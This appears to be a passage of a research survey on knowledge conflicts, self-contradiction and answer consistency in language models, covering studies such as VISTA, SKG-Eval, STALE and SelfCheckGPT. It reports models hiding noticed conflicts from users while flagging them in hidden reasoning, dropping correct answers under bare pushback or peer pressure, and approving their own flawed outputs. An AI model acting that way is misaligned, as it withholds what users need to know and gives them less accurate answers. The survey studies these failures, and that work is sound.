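When told to ignore the passage and rely on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 repeated its earlier answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it absurdly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. When told to rely only on the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that matched its own answer. It therefore had trouble ignoring either the passage or its own knowledge when told to. Stronger instructions changed the overall scores but not this pattern.

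The drop to 33.7% clearly shows a failure to follow the instruction, but gullibility may explain only part of it. The datasets behind the plausible contradictions contain questions with more than one acceptable answer, so the passage sometimes supported a reasonable answer.

Conflict matters much less when the task is only to copy or restate the input. Sun and colleagues found little effect when models had to extract a sentence from the passage. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) describes a similar test in which models turned structured data about Czech and Slovak topics into text. On a scale from 1 to 5, outputs based on false data scored only 0.05 points lower than outputs based on true data.

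That small difference depends on the judge. It was 0.05 with Kimi K3, which the researchers chose for its agreement with human annotators, but three to four times larger with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. The input can also contradict what the judge learned in training. Sun and colleagues give the example of a passage that recommends honey, sandpaper and motor oil for toothache. When asked whether a toothache can be treated at home, a model repeated this advice, which implied the expected answer, "yes". GPT-4o, acting as the judge, marked the response wrong because the advice was dangerous.

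Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, also recorded whether models told the user about the conflict. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on questions that all five could answer reliably from memory. Their false, encyclopaedia-style passages covered psychology, economics and health. They also used passages from FaithEval and from Xie and colleagues.

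Across the five models combined, most answers followed the false passage in every collection except FaithEval, whose claims are often plainly absurd. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often. Only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict. The psychology passages misled the models most and drew the fewest warnings. Gemini and the two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning, which chat products usually hide, but left it out of the explanation they gave the user.

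In a second experiment, the models had to use the false material in a realistic task, such as drafting an official leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. The five models had scored plausibility themselves, so a high score may partly mean that they missed the error, which would exaggerate the link between plausibility and missing warnings. The pattern still fits the results of Wu and colleagues and suggests that models are least likely to flag the errors that readers most need to be warned about.

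These studies show that the effect of plausibility persists in newer models. They don't establish whether models have become more or less likely to follow false passages since 2023, because the questions, passages and prompts all differ. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages were least persuasive about facts that change over time or are open to dispute. This is unfortunate for changing facts, because people most need up-to-date documents for those.

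### The dispute over the right answer

Longpre and colleagues consider the passage's answer ideal, and Bang and colleagues also think a model should be able to answer from the context even when the context is wrong. People often supply a document because the model's training is out of date. In late May 2025, for example, an assistant trained while Francis was pope needed to follow a page that named his successor.

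Wu and colleagues object that a model should not blindly repeat what it retrieves, and cite search summaries that advised people to eat rocks. The risk is greatest in medicine. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo and colleagues, 2026) gave models counterfactual medical evidence and concluded that the models arguably put too much weight on faithfulness. Even Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have good reason to doubt a nonsensical passage.

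As a result, the same behaviour can pass one test and fail another. A model that reads a false passage and answers with the truth loses a point on FaithEval's third task but gains one on ClashEval. *Thomson* (2026) avoids this problem by using only FaithEval's other two tasks, which it relates to the legal tasks of declining to answer from incomplete case materials and noticing contradictions between documents.

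In some cases, the user's instruction determines which answer is correct. The answer is Taiwan if the question is "According to the passage, whom did the United States fight?" and Germany if it is "What is true?" But many requests don't specify whether to follow the input or the facts. A user who asks for a patient leaflet based on an attached document probably wants it to match the document and to be correct, and doesn't know that the two conflict.

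One solution is for the model to report both answers. In *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) asked what a model should do when sources conflict, and tested whether it could locate the conflict and give an answer from each source. Luo and colleagues similarly want the model to flag the conflict and make clear which claims come from the document. Reporting both answers would help the user who needs the leaflet, but a strict test such as FACTS Grounding could penalise it, because the prompt doesn't support a correction from memory.

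Luo and colleagues found that models occasionally gave false warnings, reporting a conflict when the passage was based on the correct answer. A model with outdated training data might do this regularly with recent news.

### What the answers show about belief

If a model answers "Taiwan" to a question about the passage, it has used the text, and its answer is explicitly consistent with the input. But its latent belief, if it has one, may not have changed, just as a person can answer questions about a novel without believing the story.

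Asking the model whom the United States actually fought could test this further. If it answers "Germany", it has used the passage without accepting its content. If it answers "Taiwan", it may have accepted the claim, or it may still be answering from the passage. GPT-5.2's results when told to use its own knowledge are ambiguous in this way. Any acceptance may also last only while the passage remains in the prompt, because reading it doesn't change the model's parameters. The same doubt applies when answers change after long reading or debate.

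A model's chosen answer can differ from the one the rest of its response suggests. Luo and colleagues found cases, mostly from Gemini and Qwen, in which a model flagged the conflict but still chose the passage's answer. Counting only the answers would not distinguish these cases from those in which the model did not notice the conflict.

An answer of "Germany" contradicts the passage, so a checker should mark it as inconsistent with the input, but it may express a stable belief. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about documents, makes the related point that a step can reflect the model's internal reasoning and still be unfaithful to the context.

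However, one remembered answer is weak evidence of a belief. The T5 models kept their answers mainly when those answers had appeared in training, so they may have been repeating a practised response. Xie and colleagues tried to isolate firm beliefs by showing each model the background it had written and keeping only the questions on which it repeated its answer. But a model that follows almost any coherent passage would pass this check whether or not it held the belief. Sun and colleagues use a stricter test, which requires an answer to stay the same under rewording and to rule out competing answers, although they acknowledge that a tendency to agree with the user may still affect the results. Activation probes offer evidence from the model's internal state instead.

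Passage order also affected some of the answers Xie and colleagues collected. When Google's PaLM 2 received one passage supporting its remembered answer and one contradicting it, its memorisation ratio was 0.39 if the supporting passage came first and 0.72 if it came second. The evidence was the same in both cases, so many of those answers did not reflect a settled belief.

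## Contradictions and changed answers within a conversation

A model's answers can also change during a conversation, because every turn adds text to the input. Some changes are errors and others are what the user needs, so researchers have to distinguish contradictions from justified revisions.

### Telling a contradiction from a revision

Two of a model's statements contradict each other if they concern the same subject at the same time, cannot both be true, and have no correction or new evidence between them. For example, a model would contradict itself if it said that a clinic opens on Saturdays and then, without any correction or new evidence, said that the clinic is closed on Saturdays.

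| What the user does next | What the model then says | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about parking | The clinic closes every weekend | Contradiction |
| Pastes in a notice that weekend opening has ended | The clinic closes every weekend | Justified revision |
| Asks whether to come this Saturday | The clinic will be closed | Unclear |

In the unclear case, the model may have contradicted its first answer, or the clinic may generally open on Saturdays but be closed this Saturday for a public holiday.

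A model can also correct itself without new evidence, for instance by writing, "I misread the leaflet. The clinic closes on Saturdays." The two answers are still incompatible, but the user knows that the model has withdrawn the first.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes self-contradictions from acknowledged changes of position in a test of judges. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about the same document, with a single flaw planted in one conversation of each pair. When the flaw is a self-contradiction, a later turn conflicts with an earlier correct claim, for example by shifting a qualifier. In the matching good conversation, the assistant openly flags any real change of position. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the flawed turn and names the type of flaw.

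Gemini 3.1 Pro came first among 21 judges, but the ranking combines seven types of flaw, so it doesn't show how well each judge detects contradictions. Judges near the bottom labelled far too many flaws as evasion. A weak judge may therefore pick out the worse conversation without recognising what is wrong with it.

### VISTA's running list of claims

A simple detector would use an entailment model to compare each new statement with each earlier one, but sentences lose information when separated from their conversation. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that says its brother lives out of town and later says its brother lives in the city. In isolation, the two claims could describe different brothers, but the conversation makes clear that there is only one.

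VISTA evaluates conversations in which each of the assistant's turns should be based on a document. It prompts a language model to carry out these steps for every turn:

1. Split the turn into claims, using the earlier conversation to replace pronouns and bring out assumptions. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" yields one claim about embroidery and one about what the assistant knew.
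2. Compare each claim with the document and with a running list of claims from earlier turns, and mark it as verified or unverifiable.
3. Sort the unverifiable claims into contradicted claims, claims that lack evidence, subjective claims such as opinions, and abstentions such as "I don't know".
4. Add the verified and subjective claims to the running list.

In one conversation, the assistant said that people called Elvis Presley the king of rock and roll. It repeated the claim in a later turn, when the document was about Michael Jackson. VISTA could verify the repeated claim only because the earlier one was on its list.

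Such cases are rare in Lewis and colleagues' main datasets. On one of them, removing the list left accuracy at about 81.7%. Only 8 of the 888 claims that human annotators labelled were contradictions. Lewis and colleagues therefore also tested VISTA on 500 conversations from another collection. These conversations have no documents, and half contain a model-written turn that contradicts an earlier one. The table shows the percentage that each method classified correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

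| Model used as the detector | VISTA with its list | VISTA with its list and the full conversation | VISTA with the full conversation but no list | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.2 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 89.4 |
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 81.8 | 76.0 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.0 | 77.0 | 66.4 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.6 | 73.6 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 | 58.2 | 50.8 | 53.4 |

All five models did better when they could read the full conversation while checking the claims. GPT-5 improved the most, from catching 15% of the contradictions to catching 86%. Without the conversation, it may have read the claims more strictly than the other models did, since two claims about a brother could refer to different brothers. The full conversation also caused more false alarms. GPT-4o's rose from 23 to 48 of the 250 conversations without a contradiction, as calculated from the published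 percentages.

The list still helped most of the models when they had the full conversation, presumably because it picks out the statements that matter. GPT-5 gained only one point from it and did better as an ordinary judge, so stronger models may not need VISTA's extra steps.

The list also leaves out claims that lacked evidence. Suppose an assistant says without support that a clinic employs a dentist, and later says that the clinic has no dentist. The first claim isn't on the list, so the detector can find the contradiction only if it also reads the conversation.

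### SKG-Eval's graph of commitments

Shil and Samui (2026), in *SKG-Eval*, use a language model only to extract facts and leave the comparison to fixed rules. They argue that entailment models often miss a changed number in otherwise identical sentences, opposite verbs in sentences with different wording, and conflicts with statements too far back for the model to read. Their method works as follows:

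1. A language model turns each reply into facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "skipping breakfast – slows – metabolism". It labels each fact as a statement, a piece of advice or a hypothetical. It also records whether several values can be true at once, as with a person's hobbies, or only one, as with a date of birth.
2. A program stores the facts in a graph, a network that links subjects to objects, and records the turn each fact came from. It merges names with similar meanings so that related facts are connected.
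3. If the user asks for a change, with words such as "change that to" or "instead", the program sets aside the facts that the user has revised.
4. The program compares each new fact with the remaining earlier facts about the same thing. It looks for a negation in only one of them, opposite relations such as "causes" and "prevents", different numbers, and two values where only one is possible.
5. Each rule has a confidence value. The turn's coherence score is 1 minus the highest confidence among the conflicts found.

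In a worked example, an assistant says that skipping breakfast slows metabolism, and three turns later that it has no effect on metabolic rate. The negation rule applies with a confidence of 0.95, so the coherence score is 0.05. The overall score also includes relevance to the question, which is 0.80 here, and connection to the earlier conversation, which is 1:

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.615

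That score would just exceed the pass mark of 0.60 despite the contradiction. SKG-Eval therefore caps the overall score at 0.40 whenever coherence falls below 0.60, so this turn fails.

In another example, a user gives a coffee brand's slogan as "Morning Spark: Fueling your day" and later asks the assistant to change it to "Morning Spark: Relax and unwind". If the program didn't set revised facts aside, it could treat the new slogan as a contradiction of the old one.

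This step depends on the wording of the user's request, so it would not exempt an assistant that noticed and corrected its own mistake. It would also not exempt one that responded correctly to a pasted notice, unless the user's message signalled a change.

Shil and Samui tested SKG-Eval on six hand-built conversations designed to trigger particular rules in the method. Its average F1 score was 79.8%, compared with 60.4% for a GPT-4o judge that read the full history. Because the test was small and targeted conflicts that the rules cover, it is weak evidence of how many contradictions SKG-Eval would find in ordinary use.

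### Facts that go out of date without a correction

People often reveal that something has changed without saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who says they cycle to work every day and, months later, that they have just broken a leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but an assistant should take the injury into account when planning their commute. *STALE* tests an assistant's memory of facts about the user rather than the consistency of its own claims, but both require judging whether an earlier statement still holds.

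In half of the test, the new message concerns the same fact as the old one. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact affects another, as with the broken leg and the commute. Each of the 400 scenarios comes with up to 150,000 tokens of conversation and three questions:

- **Direct question:** Does the user still cycle to work?
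- **False premise:** Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?
- **Practical request:** Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The table shows how often models took the change into account. The first percentage in each pair is for changes to the same fact, and the second is for knock-on effects.

| Model | Direct question | False premise | Practical request | Overall |
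|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |

Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, usually accepted an outdated premise in the user's request. A contradiction detector could miss this failure because the response, such as a bicycle maintenance plan, agrees with what the user said earlier, even though that information no longer applies.

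A system can retrieve the new information and still make the mistake. A memory system called LightMem retrieved the update for 77.5% of the false-premise questions, but 99% of its answers in those cases were wrong. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that selects which stored facts to retire when new information arrives. With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, it raised overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. It helped least with practical requests, where it reached only 32% and 43%.

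Experts checked the scenarios, but some of the answers are still debatable. In one example, a user has settled in Portland and later finds in their boot a bark scorpion that relentless dry heat has driven indoors. Chao and colleagues treat this as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be travelling. Under the test for contradictions, this would be an unclear case, and a cautious assistant would ask whether the user has moved.

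### Changed answers under repeated questioning

Users may also challenge an answer without adding any information. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, asked models multiple-choice questions and then repeated a short challenge for nine turns. They set the temperature to 0 to minimise random variation. The table shows accuracy on 2,985 maths problems for the first answer and the worst later turn.

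| Challenge | GPT-4.1 nano | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| "Think again" | 30.3% → 24.6% | 40.7% → 30.1% |
| "Are you sure?" | 31.6% → 26.8% | 41.4% → 36.4% |
| "You are wrong" | 31.5% → 19.1% | 41.0% → 29.1% |

As a control, He and colleagues repeated 500 of the questions to Gemini without a challenge. Its accuracy varied by no more than 2.8 points, so the challenges seem to explain most of the decline.

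In another version, each challenge came with a reworded question. After five rounds of "You are wrong", Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on maths problems had fallen from 80.4% to as low as 50.0%. GPT-4o lost at most about five percentage points on questions from a range of subjects. All these models are now old, and He and colleagues did not calculate error bars.

When a model changes its answer after the prompt "Think again", it has received no new evidence, but the change can still be a valid correction if the model finds a mistake in its working. The researchers sent "You are wrong" whether the answer was right or wrong, so that message wasn't evidence of a mistake either.

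Accuracy also hides some of the changes. If ten right answers become wrong and ten wrong answers become right, accuracy stays the same although 20 answers have changed. He and colleagues therefore estimated the two rates separately. If *a* is the current accuracy, *p* the chance that a right answer becomes wrong in the next turn and *q* the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, then:

next accuracy = *a*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*)*q*

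Suppose a model's initial accuracy (*a*) is 40%, and each turn it changes 10% of its correct answers to wrong ones (*p*) and 5% of its wrong answers to correct ones (*q*). Its accuracy falls to 39% after one turn. If the rates stay constant, accuracy settles at *q* / (*p* + *q*), or about 33%, whatever its starting value, so a model that starts below this level improves. GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy on very hard exam questions rose from about 10% to 12%, possibly because it switched answers at random and most of its first answers were wrong.

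The long-run values are projections and can differ greatly from what He and colleagues observed. For Gemini under "Are you sure?", the formula predicts an eventual accuracy of 25.8%, but the lowest accuracy observed in ten turns was 36.4%. The method also treats all wrong answers the same, so it doesn't count a switch from one wrong option to another.

### Positions after debate, persuasion, reading and research

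Longer interactions can change answers even when nobody directly challenges them. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions before and after four activities:

- **Debate:** two models took opposite sides and tried to convince each other.
- **Persuasion:** one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's position with an assigned technique, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy.
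- **Reading:** a model read political texts of up to 80,000 words.
- **Research:** a model searched the web for material on a political topic or figure and took notes.

Geng and colleagues measured models' positions by asking them to choose between a supporting and an opposing statement, and by giving them tasks in which the choice of a tool or action implied a position. For example, a model could show support for veganism by choosing a statement in favor of it or by choosing a vegan restaurant. The researchers used GPT-5 mini to classify the position each action implied.

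The table gives the percentage of cases in which the position changed. The first number in each pair is for statements and the second for actions. The persuasion results are for the technique of presenting facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
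| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after debate. On a separate scale from 0 to 100, its answers moved an average of 29 points away from its original side. With the other persuasion techniques, it changed its stated position in 61% to 66% of cases, compared with 15% to 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.

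These changes are not necessarily errors. The debates and persuasion attempts covered moral dilemmas, many of which have no agreed answer, and potentially harmful requests that one model would accept and another refuse. A model that switched from accepting such a request to refusing it may have improved. A good argument can also justify a change of position, but Geng and colleagues did not assess whether the arguments were good enough to do so.

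Reading and research had smaller effects, but those tests used 51 political survey questions, so the difference may come partly from the topics. Reading usually moved the models' stated positions towards the politics of the text. Conservative texts had larger effects, probably because the models started with mostly progressive answers and had more room to move towards conservative ones. Research may have had less effect than reading because the research system kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books.

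Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most closely related to each survey question to test whether particular information caused the changes. With conservative texts, Grok 4's position still changed in 83% to 90% of cases, compared with 90% for the full texts. They concluded that the texts' broader framing mattered more than specific information. But the related sentences on their own also changed Grok's position in 77% to 90% of cases, so specific information may also have been enough to cause the changes. The experiment used only six texts and ten survey questions.

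Statements and actions often changed at different rates. After persuasion, GPT-5's statements changed much more often than its actions, while the opposite was true of Claude Sonnet 4. In longer persuasion attempts, most changes in statements came early, while actions continued to change in later rounds. Even equal rates would not show that a model's statements and actions matched, because the changes could occur on different questions.

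The main comparison does not show how much answers change when models are asked the same question twice with nothing in between, so some of the smallest changes may be ordinary variation. The conversation or text was also still in the prompt when the models answered again, so any change may have been temporary, as with false passages.

Geng and colleagues use "belief" to mean what models say and do, and leave a fuller examination of models' internal states to later work. They acknowledge that models, like people, can say and do things that don't match their beliefs. Their results therefore show that the models' positions were easy to change, but not whether a latent belief also changed. The results come from 2025 models, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

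### What a contradiction count misses

Suppose three assistants answer ten questions about a clinic leaflet, and then answer them again later in the same conversation.

| Assistant | Definite final answers | Contradictions | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects its two mistakes | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Repeats its two mistakes | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Avoids eight of the questions | 2 | 0 | 2 |

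The first assistant is the most useful, but it scores worst if the detector counts corrections as contradictions. Separating openly marked corrections from other changes would help, but the researchers would still need to check each correction against the leaflet.

The third assistant doesn't contradict itself because it makes few commitments. VISTA doesn't add an answer such as "I don't know" to its running list, so later claims can't contradict it. Shil and Samui found that several models with almost perfect coherence scores did worse overall because their replies were less relevant or less connected to the conversation. Tang and colleagues count evasion and unnecessary refusal as separate flaws, which makes it harder for a model to do well by saying little.

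Longer conversations also create more opportunities for contradictions. Ten claims form 45 pairs, while 30 claims form 435, although most pairs concern different subjects. A count of contradictions is therefore hard to interpret without the number of claims.

Counting contradictions within one conversation doesn't detect conflicts between separate runs. It also doesn't detect when a model switches its secret object during a guessing game, if every written answer fits both objects.

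## Comparing separate answers to the same or related questions

Researchers can compare answers from separate conversations by repeating a prompt, rephrasing it or asking logically related questions. Repeating a prompt shows only how much the answers vary because of random sampling. Rephrasing it also shows whether they depend on the wording. Related questions can expose a conflict between answers that are each stable. For example, a model might answer "40" however it is asked how many beds a clinic has, and still answer "yes" whenever it is asked whether the clinic has more than 50.

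### Pairwise consistency and semantic entropy

Suppose five runs produce the answers "40", "Forty beds", "It has 40 beds", "There are 40" and "60 beds". The simplest measure is pairwise consistency, the share of answer pairs that agree. Five answers form 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. The four matching answers form 6 of them, so the score is 0.6, although 80% of the answers give the same number.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how widely the answers are spread over different meanings. A program first groups the answers that mean the same thing. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, then:

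semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

The two groups contain 0.8 and 0.2 of the answers, so the entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.50 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if all five answers meant the same thing and ln 5, or about 1.61 nats, if each meant something different.

Grouping by meaning matters because all five answers are worded differently. If the program treated each wording as a separate answer, the entropy would be 1.61, and the model would seem to be guessing when it mostly gives the same number. Programs usually group two answers if each entails the other, so "40 beds" and "40 beds and a dentist" go in separate groups. Mistakes by the entailment model therefore affect the score.

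Small samples can hide disagreement. A model that answers "40" 80% of the time and "60" otherwise has about a one-in-three chance of giving five identical answers in a row, but only about a one-in-800 chance of giving 30. A temperature of 0 can also hide disagreement, because the model then always continues with the most likely text. It would answer "40" every time even if "60" were almost as likely.

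### SelfCheckGPT and triggered contradictions, 2023

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) looked for false statements by checking whether a model's answers differed between runs, without consulting a source. They expected a model to repeat facts it had learned well but vary details it had made up.

In "SelfCheckGPT," Manakul et al. (2023) had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. For each one, they generated 20 more passages from the same prompt at a temperature of 1 and compared every sentence of the original with all 20. In the most accurate version, a judge decides whether each new passage supports the sentence. The sentence's score is the fraction of passages that don't support it, so if 14 of the 20 don't, it scores 0.7. A higher score means the sentence is more likely to be false.

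Human annotators found some false information in 73% of the sentences. The researchers measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many flagged sentences are false as the threshold for flagging varies. Random scores would give 73%. SelfCheckGPT reached 93.4%, compared with 87.5% for the best score based on GPT-3's own word probabilities. Its average scores for passages had a correlation of 0.78 with the annotators' scores.

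That correlation rose to 0.86 when the judge compared each sentence with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article rather than with repeated samples. Repeated samples are therefore useful when no source is available, but a source is better. One likely reason is that a falsehood the model repeats in most samples looks well supported.

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, used a more targeted kind of repetition:

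1. A model writes a description of something, such as the PlayStation 4.
2. For each sentence, a program extracts a subject, a relation and an object, then hides the object. The model sees the preceding text and writes a new sentence to fill the gap.
3. A judge reads both sentences in context and decides whether they contradict each other.
4. If they do, a model removes the conflicting information from the original sentence.

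In one case, ChatGPT called the PlayStation 4 the eighth generation of the PlayStation series and then, in the new sentence, the fourth. The revised text kept only the release year, 2013. This removed the error but left out the correct generation, the fourth.

The method found contradictions for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences, and its detector had an F1 score of about 80%. In 63.1% of the contradictions, both sentences were false, so choosing the better of the two would often not have helped. These results are for 2023 models. The 17.7% rate doesn't measure how often a reader would have seen a contradiction, because the second sentence in each pair was written only for the test.

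### ParaRel and rephrased facts

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tests whether models give the same answer when a sentence is rephrased. It introduces ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as the one between a television series and its original channel. A model fills in the blanks in "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___", and the answers should match. For a relation with *n* patterns, each fact yields *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of answers to compare.

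Elazar and colleagues measured consistency only for the 31 relations with a single correct answer, because two different answers can both be right when a relation has several. Greece, for example, borders both Albania and Bulgaria. The researchers also made the task easier by limiting the models to plausible answers, such as cities for a place of birth.

The experiments used BERT and similar models, which predict missing words and are far smaller than today's chat models. The table gives some of the results as percentages and includes a baseline that always chooses the most common answer for each relation.

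| Model | Correct on the original pattern | Pairwise consistency | Correct on every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 23.1 | 100.0 | 23.1 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7 | 52.1 | 23.8 |

The baseline is perfectly consistent because it ignores the subject of the question. If NBC were the most common channel in the data, the baseline would name NBC for every series. *UniArk* (2024) also notes that predictions can match without being accurate, and adds a measure of consistency among correct predictions.

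BERT-large's answers still agreed more often for facts it got right with at least one pattern (65.2% of the time) than for facts it never got right (48.1%). Agreement is therefore some evidence that a model has learned a fact, but much weaker evidence than a check of its answers against the facts.

### From consistent answers to beliefs, 2021

Elazar and colleagues described their subject as factual knowledge. Two other works from the same year used similar tests but asked what models believe.

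Kassner and colleagues argued in *BeliefBank* (2021) that inconsistent answers make it hard to identify what a model believes. They added a memory that stores the model's answers and a program that revises conflicting ones. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a swallow is a bird and 60% confident that a swallow is not an animal. Given the rule that all birds are animals, the program can resolve the conflict with the smallest penalty by reversing the less confident answer. The system includes relevant stored answers in later prompts.

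This made the answers more consistent and accurate in a controlled test. However, the beliefs belong to the whole system, including its memory. The model alone might still answer that a swallow is not an animal.

Hase, Diab and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, looked for beliefs in the model itself. They used "belief" to mean a state that carries information about the world, a minimal sense that the philosopher Daniel Dennett had applied even to thermostats. They tested whether the model's answers stayed consistent across paraphrases and logical implications. They also adjusted the model's parameters to change one answer, then checked whether the answers that depended on it changed while unrelated ones stayed the same.

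That last test is more informative than counting matches, because two answers may agree by coincidence. If changing one also changes the other, they probably have a common basis. Hase and colleagues concluded that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

### Judging what the same model generated

Many AI systems now have a model check its own work, which assumes that it applies the same standards when writing and when checking. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested this assumption on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule. Each of their 12 tests has a model produce something with a given property, then asks the same model whether it has that property. The tests are of three kinds:

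- **Multiple-choice questions:** the model rewrites a question so that "none of the above" is correct, then tries to answer it.
- **Reasoning:** the model gives an answer with a certain kind of explanation, such as a deliberately flawed one, then judges the result.
- **Examples and attributes:** the model gives an example of a concept or lists its attributes, then judges whether they fit.

In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch, including that it is clearly marked and strategically important. The model then judged that the line didn't have all of these attributes.

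Mancoridis and Hitzig corrected agreement scores for chance with the same formula as Cohen's kappa, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaged over the models, agreement was 0.89 when the models gave a valid example of a concept and then judged it. It was −0.08, slightly below chance, when they gave a correct answer with an incomplete explanation. The tests need no answer key, which makes them easy to automate but also lets a model pass by giving a wrong answer, such as a penguin as an example of a mammal, and then approving it.

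The researchers then compared these scores with how often the models repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after the researchers accounted for scores on medical exam questions. In the fitted statistical model, a rise of 0.2 in consistency multiplies the odds of a mistake by about 1.25. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the consistency dilemma, because consistency is useful in automated systems but seems to come with more of these mistakes.

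The evidence for a dilemma is weak. The pattern appears only when the ten models are compared with each other. Within a single model, higher consistency on a concept didn't predict more mistakes involving that concept. The link also weakened substantially when Mancoridis and Hitzig removed the test with incomplete explanations. Some models may tend to approve whatever they read, which would raise their consistency wherever approval counts as agreement and could also lead them to accept medical advice with important omissions. The researchers acknowledge that they have not fully separated this bias from consistency. The result does show that a high consistency score doesn't guarantee reliability.

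### Neighbouring facts and social pressure

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, showed that a model can give the same answer in every run and still be easily led to change it. They selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 runs. When they then showed the model a conversation in which other AI agents had all given the same wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

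A unanimous wrong answer is strong pressure, although the paper's abstract calls this interference mild. It could also count as evidence, since a person might reasonably reconsider an answer that everyone else rejected. The size of the drop also depends on the set-up. In the main experiments, the same model's accuracy under unanimous wrong answers was between 62% and 81%, depending on the facts, and it rose markedly when a single agent gave the right answer.

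Xu and colleagues proposed that a model's answers would be more robust if it also knew related facts. They built a collection of 2,000 facts, each with an average of about eight neighbouring questions. For example, if the answer to the main question is the mathematician Marcelo Viana, the neighbouring questions ask about Viana. The neighbour-consistency score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for the neighbouring questions.

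Suppose a model always answers the main question correctly and gets three neighbouring questions right in 100%, 90% and 40% of runs. The score is 1 × (1 × 0.9 × 0.4)^(1/3), or about 0.71. If the model never answered one of the neighbouring questions correctly, the score would be 0.

The researchers took facts that the models answered with perfect agreement and compared the 35% that had the highest neighbour scores to the 35% that had the lowest. The table shows how much accuracy fell, relative to its starting level, when another agent gave a wrong answer or discussed a misleading alternative.

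| Model | High neighbour score | Low neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

The score therefore predicts robustness that cannot be detected by repetition alone. Xu and colleagues interpret it as a sign of a structured belief, but familiarity could explain much of the result. The high-scoring facts were also better known and easier. A model may have read about them more often in training, which would help it answer both the main and neighbouring questions and resist pressure.

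The neighbouring questions also need not be logically connected to the main one. A model could correctly answer questions about the rest of Viana's career and wrongly deny that he was a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, without contradicting itself. The score counts correct answers, so it needs an answer key. A consistently wrong model would score badly, but only because the researchers already knew the correct answers.

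### Training on relations between answers

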